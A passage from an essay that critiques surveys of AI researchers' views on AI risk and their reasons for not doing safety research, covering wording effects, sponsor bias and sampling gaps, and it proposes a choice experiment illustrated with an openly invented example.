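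The 3.4% also depends on how the London team divided its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. One answer under safety was that AGI is approaching "but we are not ready". Together, the five categories cover at most 12% of answers, and less if some answers had more than one label. Broader categories could have made this one of the leading concerns, although combining "malicious use" and "misuse" would also have produced a larger category. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges the role of judgement and writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

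Numerical answers can also change a lot with the wording. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task. They gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and this group forecast an even chance within 17 years. The other half, who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, forecast an even chance within 34 years.

An experiment by another team, which Grace discusses in the *FAQ*, produced an even bigger difference. Its respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that somebody who means one in a million would be unlikely to write 5% when 0% and 1% are available,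 and that nobody seems to have repeated the result. Grace's reply is a good defence of the claim that many researchers see a real risk, but it doesn't make the exact figure of 5% reliable.

The London question shows which worries come to mind first, while the ESPAI questions show how likely people think a particular outcome is once someone has raised it. Unprompted worries may better predict what people will work on, since researchers usually choose projects without anyone prompting them to consider particular outcomes. But people don't necessarily work on what worries them most. Someone who mainly fears unemployment, for example, may not know how to reduce it with machine learning.

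### Do the sponsors shape the answers?

In Scientific American, several researchers complained that AI Impacts had built its own concerns into the survey. Dietterich objected that some questions required respondents to assume that people would eventually build machines better than humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

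Dietterich's objection has little effect on the best-known result. AI Impacts also asked about extinction or similar disempowerment without telling respondents to assume that such machines would exist, and the median answer was still 5%. It asked half of the respondents about everyday dangers such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. Grace admits that it isn't clear which "extremely bad outcomes" respondents had in mind, and that some mentioned disasters other than extinction.

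Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anybody. It uses much of the money raised for the survey to pay respondents, to reduce the bias that critics worry about. Grace also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of well-known organisations concerned with AI risk, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

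These replies make deliberate distortion unlikely, but a sponsor can influence a survey without anyone cheating. People who care about extinction write questions about it, and funders who care about it pay for those surveys rather than others. Even if respondents answer every question honestly, readers may get a false impression of how much time respondents spend thinking about extinction.

The London team had its own point of view. It works on responsible innovation, with funding from a British research programme on responsible AI. O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% as "a corrective" to a focus on long-term, speculative risks, and they accuse ESPAI of treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. AI Impacts complains that the London team reported no effort to measure non-response bias and excluded 20% of its completed questionnaires. The two teams could usefully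 write a questionnaire together and agree beforehand on how to interpret the results.

### When the interviewer is also a recruiter

Many of the people who study why researchers avoid safety work want those researchers to take it up. Gates recommended the first transcripts to readers "interested in doing outreach with AI researchers". AI Safety Support, Arkose and MATS Research all helped people enter the field, and Hobbhahn was trying to interest the academics he talked to in AI safety.

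Who runs a study can affect who takes part, even when the invitation doesn't mention safety. Gates expected that the more senior researchers they picked by hand would not have talked to them without payment. An organisation that advertises to its own followers will hear mainly from people who want what it offers. It will also tend to ask about problems it could solve. For example, a group that runs a mentoring programme has more reason to ask about mentors than to ask whether people find its subject boring.

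Politeness also makes the answers harder to interpret. Pew Research Center notes that when an interviewer is present, people are more likely to agree with statements and can be more inclined to give answers that make them look good. That would raise the number of interviewees who said the alignment argument was valid or that they might work on it. But politeness can also make people hide their scepticism when they explain why they won't work on alignment. It is kinder to tell an alignment enthusiast that you lack the skills than that you find the subject silly, so the interviews may overstate how often poor fit is the reason and understate how often disbelief is.

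Interviewees who feel that someone is recruiting them may instead defend their own work and sound more hostile to safety research than they are. Others will avoid giving reasons that make them look selfish, such as that safety work pays less, so career motives may be more common than the interviews suggest. These biases partly cancel out, but nobody has measured how large any of them is.

Better wording can make awkward answers easier to give. Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether "things came up" that kept them from voting, which gives non-voters a respectable excuse. A questionnaire for researchers could mention that many people decide against safety work because of money, career prospects or doubts about the arguments, and then ask which of these applied to them. An anonymous form or an interviewer with no stake in the answer would also help.

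### Who is missing

Only 4 of Gates's 97 interviewees worked in China, as did 8% of the London respondents who named a country. The London questionnaire was available only in English. China is one of the world's largest producers of AI research, and a researcher in Beijing may have different funders and supervisors, and fewer safety organisations nearby. AI Impacts found that people who took their first degree in Asia are more worried about extinction, but many of them now work elsewhere, and researchers in China may answer differently.

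Company staff are better represented, but most surveys reach only those who publish. Of the London respondents, 23% worked in companies, government or the public sector. Those in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and 7% of them named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% of other respondents. A university sample therefore can't safely substitute for company researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues expect company researchers to become harder to reach as AI research moves into firms that prefer secrecy. Surveys would then miss some of the people who build the most capable systems, whose reasons may involve managers, share options or confidentiality agreements that don't affect doctoral students.

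The least studied people are students who have never considered safety. Surveys that invite people based on their papers reach students only after they have chosen a topic and published on it, while safety courses reach those who are already curious. In the London sample, 93% had a graduate degree. To learn how someone ends up in computer vision without ever thinking about alignment, researchers would have to interview students before they choose a supervisor and again afterwards.

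### Answers from before ChatGPT

Gates finished the interviews about eight months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The conversations used GPT-3 to illustrate how far AI had come, so any reason that depended on what AI could do in early 2022 may be out of date. Interviewees who thought advanced AI would never exist most often said they couldn't see it coming from the progress AI was making then. Others' predictions of when advanced AI would arrive may also have changed, as the ESPAI forecast did between 2022 and 2023. The demand for examples of misalignment in existing systems may be different now too. Researchers who felt too far from the forefront to contribute may also feel differently, because far more researchers now work with large language models.

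Such changes don't necessarily bring people into safety research. Someone who wanted examples in 2022 may now have plenty and be working on them, or may have decided that large companies have the problem under control or that it is too late to start. The share who had heard of AI alignment, 41% in the interviews, has presumably changed too, but we can't tell what people think of the work from whether they know the term.

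Other answers depended less on the technology. The neuroscientist who would rather study the brain, for example, could give the same reason today. Answers about careers may have changed, since most of the 38 doctoral students Gates interviewed will have graduated by now, and some may have students of their own.

### A study that would do better

Most of these weaknesses come from asking people to explain themselves. A research team could instead show each participant perhaps 15 pairs of projects and ask them to pick one from each pair. The projects would vary at random in topic, annual funding, the chance of a paper at a leading conference, and whether the participant's supervisor or manager supported the idea. Because these features vary independently, the team could estimate how much each one matters, much as Morris and colleagues did for homes. *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective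 Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) presents another way to test whether people know the weights behind their choices.

The projects offered to participants would have to vary in whether they are about safety and in how close they are to the participant's current work. Carlos, Anil and Beth all said "it's not my area", but their choices would clearly differ. Carlos would turn down anything far from speech recognition, whether or not it was about safety. Anil would turn down safety projects even in his own field. Beth would accept a safety project as soon as it offered her the same chance of a paper.

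Here is an invented result for projects equally close to people's current work. The team gives each project a score:

score = 0.04 × *F* + 0.03 × *P* + 0.8 × *V* − 0.6 × *S*

*F* is annual funding in thousands of dollars, and *P* is the percentage chance of a paper. *V* is 1 if the supervisor supports the project and 0 otherwise, and *S* is 1 for a safety project and 0 otherwise. The share of people who choose the safety project is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the safety project's score minus the other project's.

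| Extra annual funding for the safety project | Share choosing it, other things equal |
|---|---|
| $0 | 35% |
| $5,000 | 40% |
| $10,000 | 45% |
| $15,000 | 50% |
| $20,000 | 55% |

With equal funding, the safety topic lowers a project's score by 0.6. Each extra $1,000 adds 0.04, so it takes $15,000 a year to offset the topic (0.6 / 0.04 = 15). An extra 20 percentage points in the chance of a paper would also offset it. A supervisor's support is worth $20,000 by this measure, so a funder in this invented field might achieve more by persuading supervisors than by raising grants. The team would also have to estimate prices for different groups, because an overall price of $15,000 could combine people who need no extra money with people who would refuse almost any amount.

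Choosing a project on a screen commits participants to nothing, so some of the choices should have consequences. Morris and colleagues had participants watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen. A funder could similarly hold a lottery, announced before participants start, and pay for one of the projects chosen by each winner, with, say, one participant in ten winning. The team would then follow all the participants for two years and record their papers, grants and job moves. Among those who chose a safety project, comparing lottery winners with losers would show how much the money changed what people did.

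The team should recruit in Chinese as well as English and include company staff and new students. The invitation should not mention safety, and the projects should cover enough other subjects that participants can't easily guess that the team is studying safety. After the last choice, each participant would explain in their own words what had mattered most. The team could then check how often people who said "it's not my area" had turned down safety projects within their own area.
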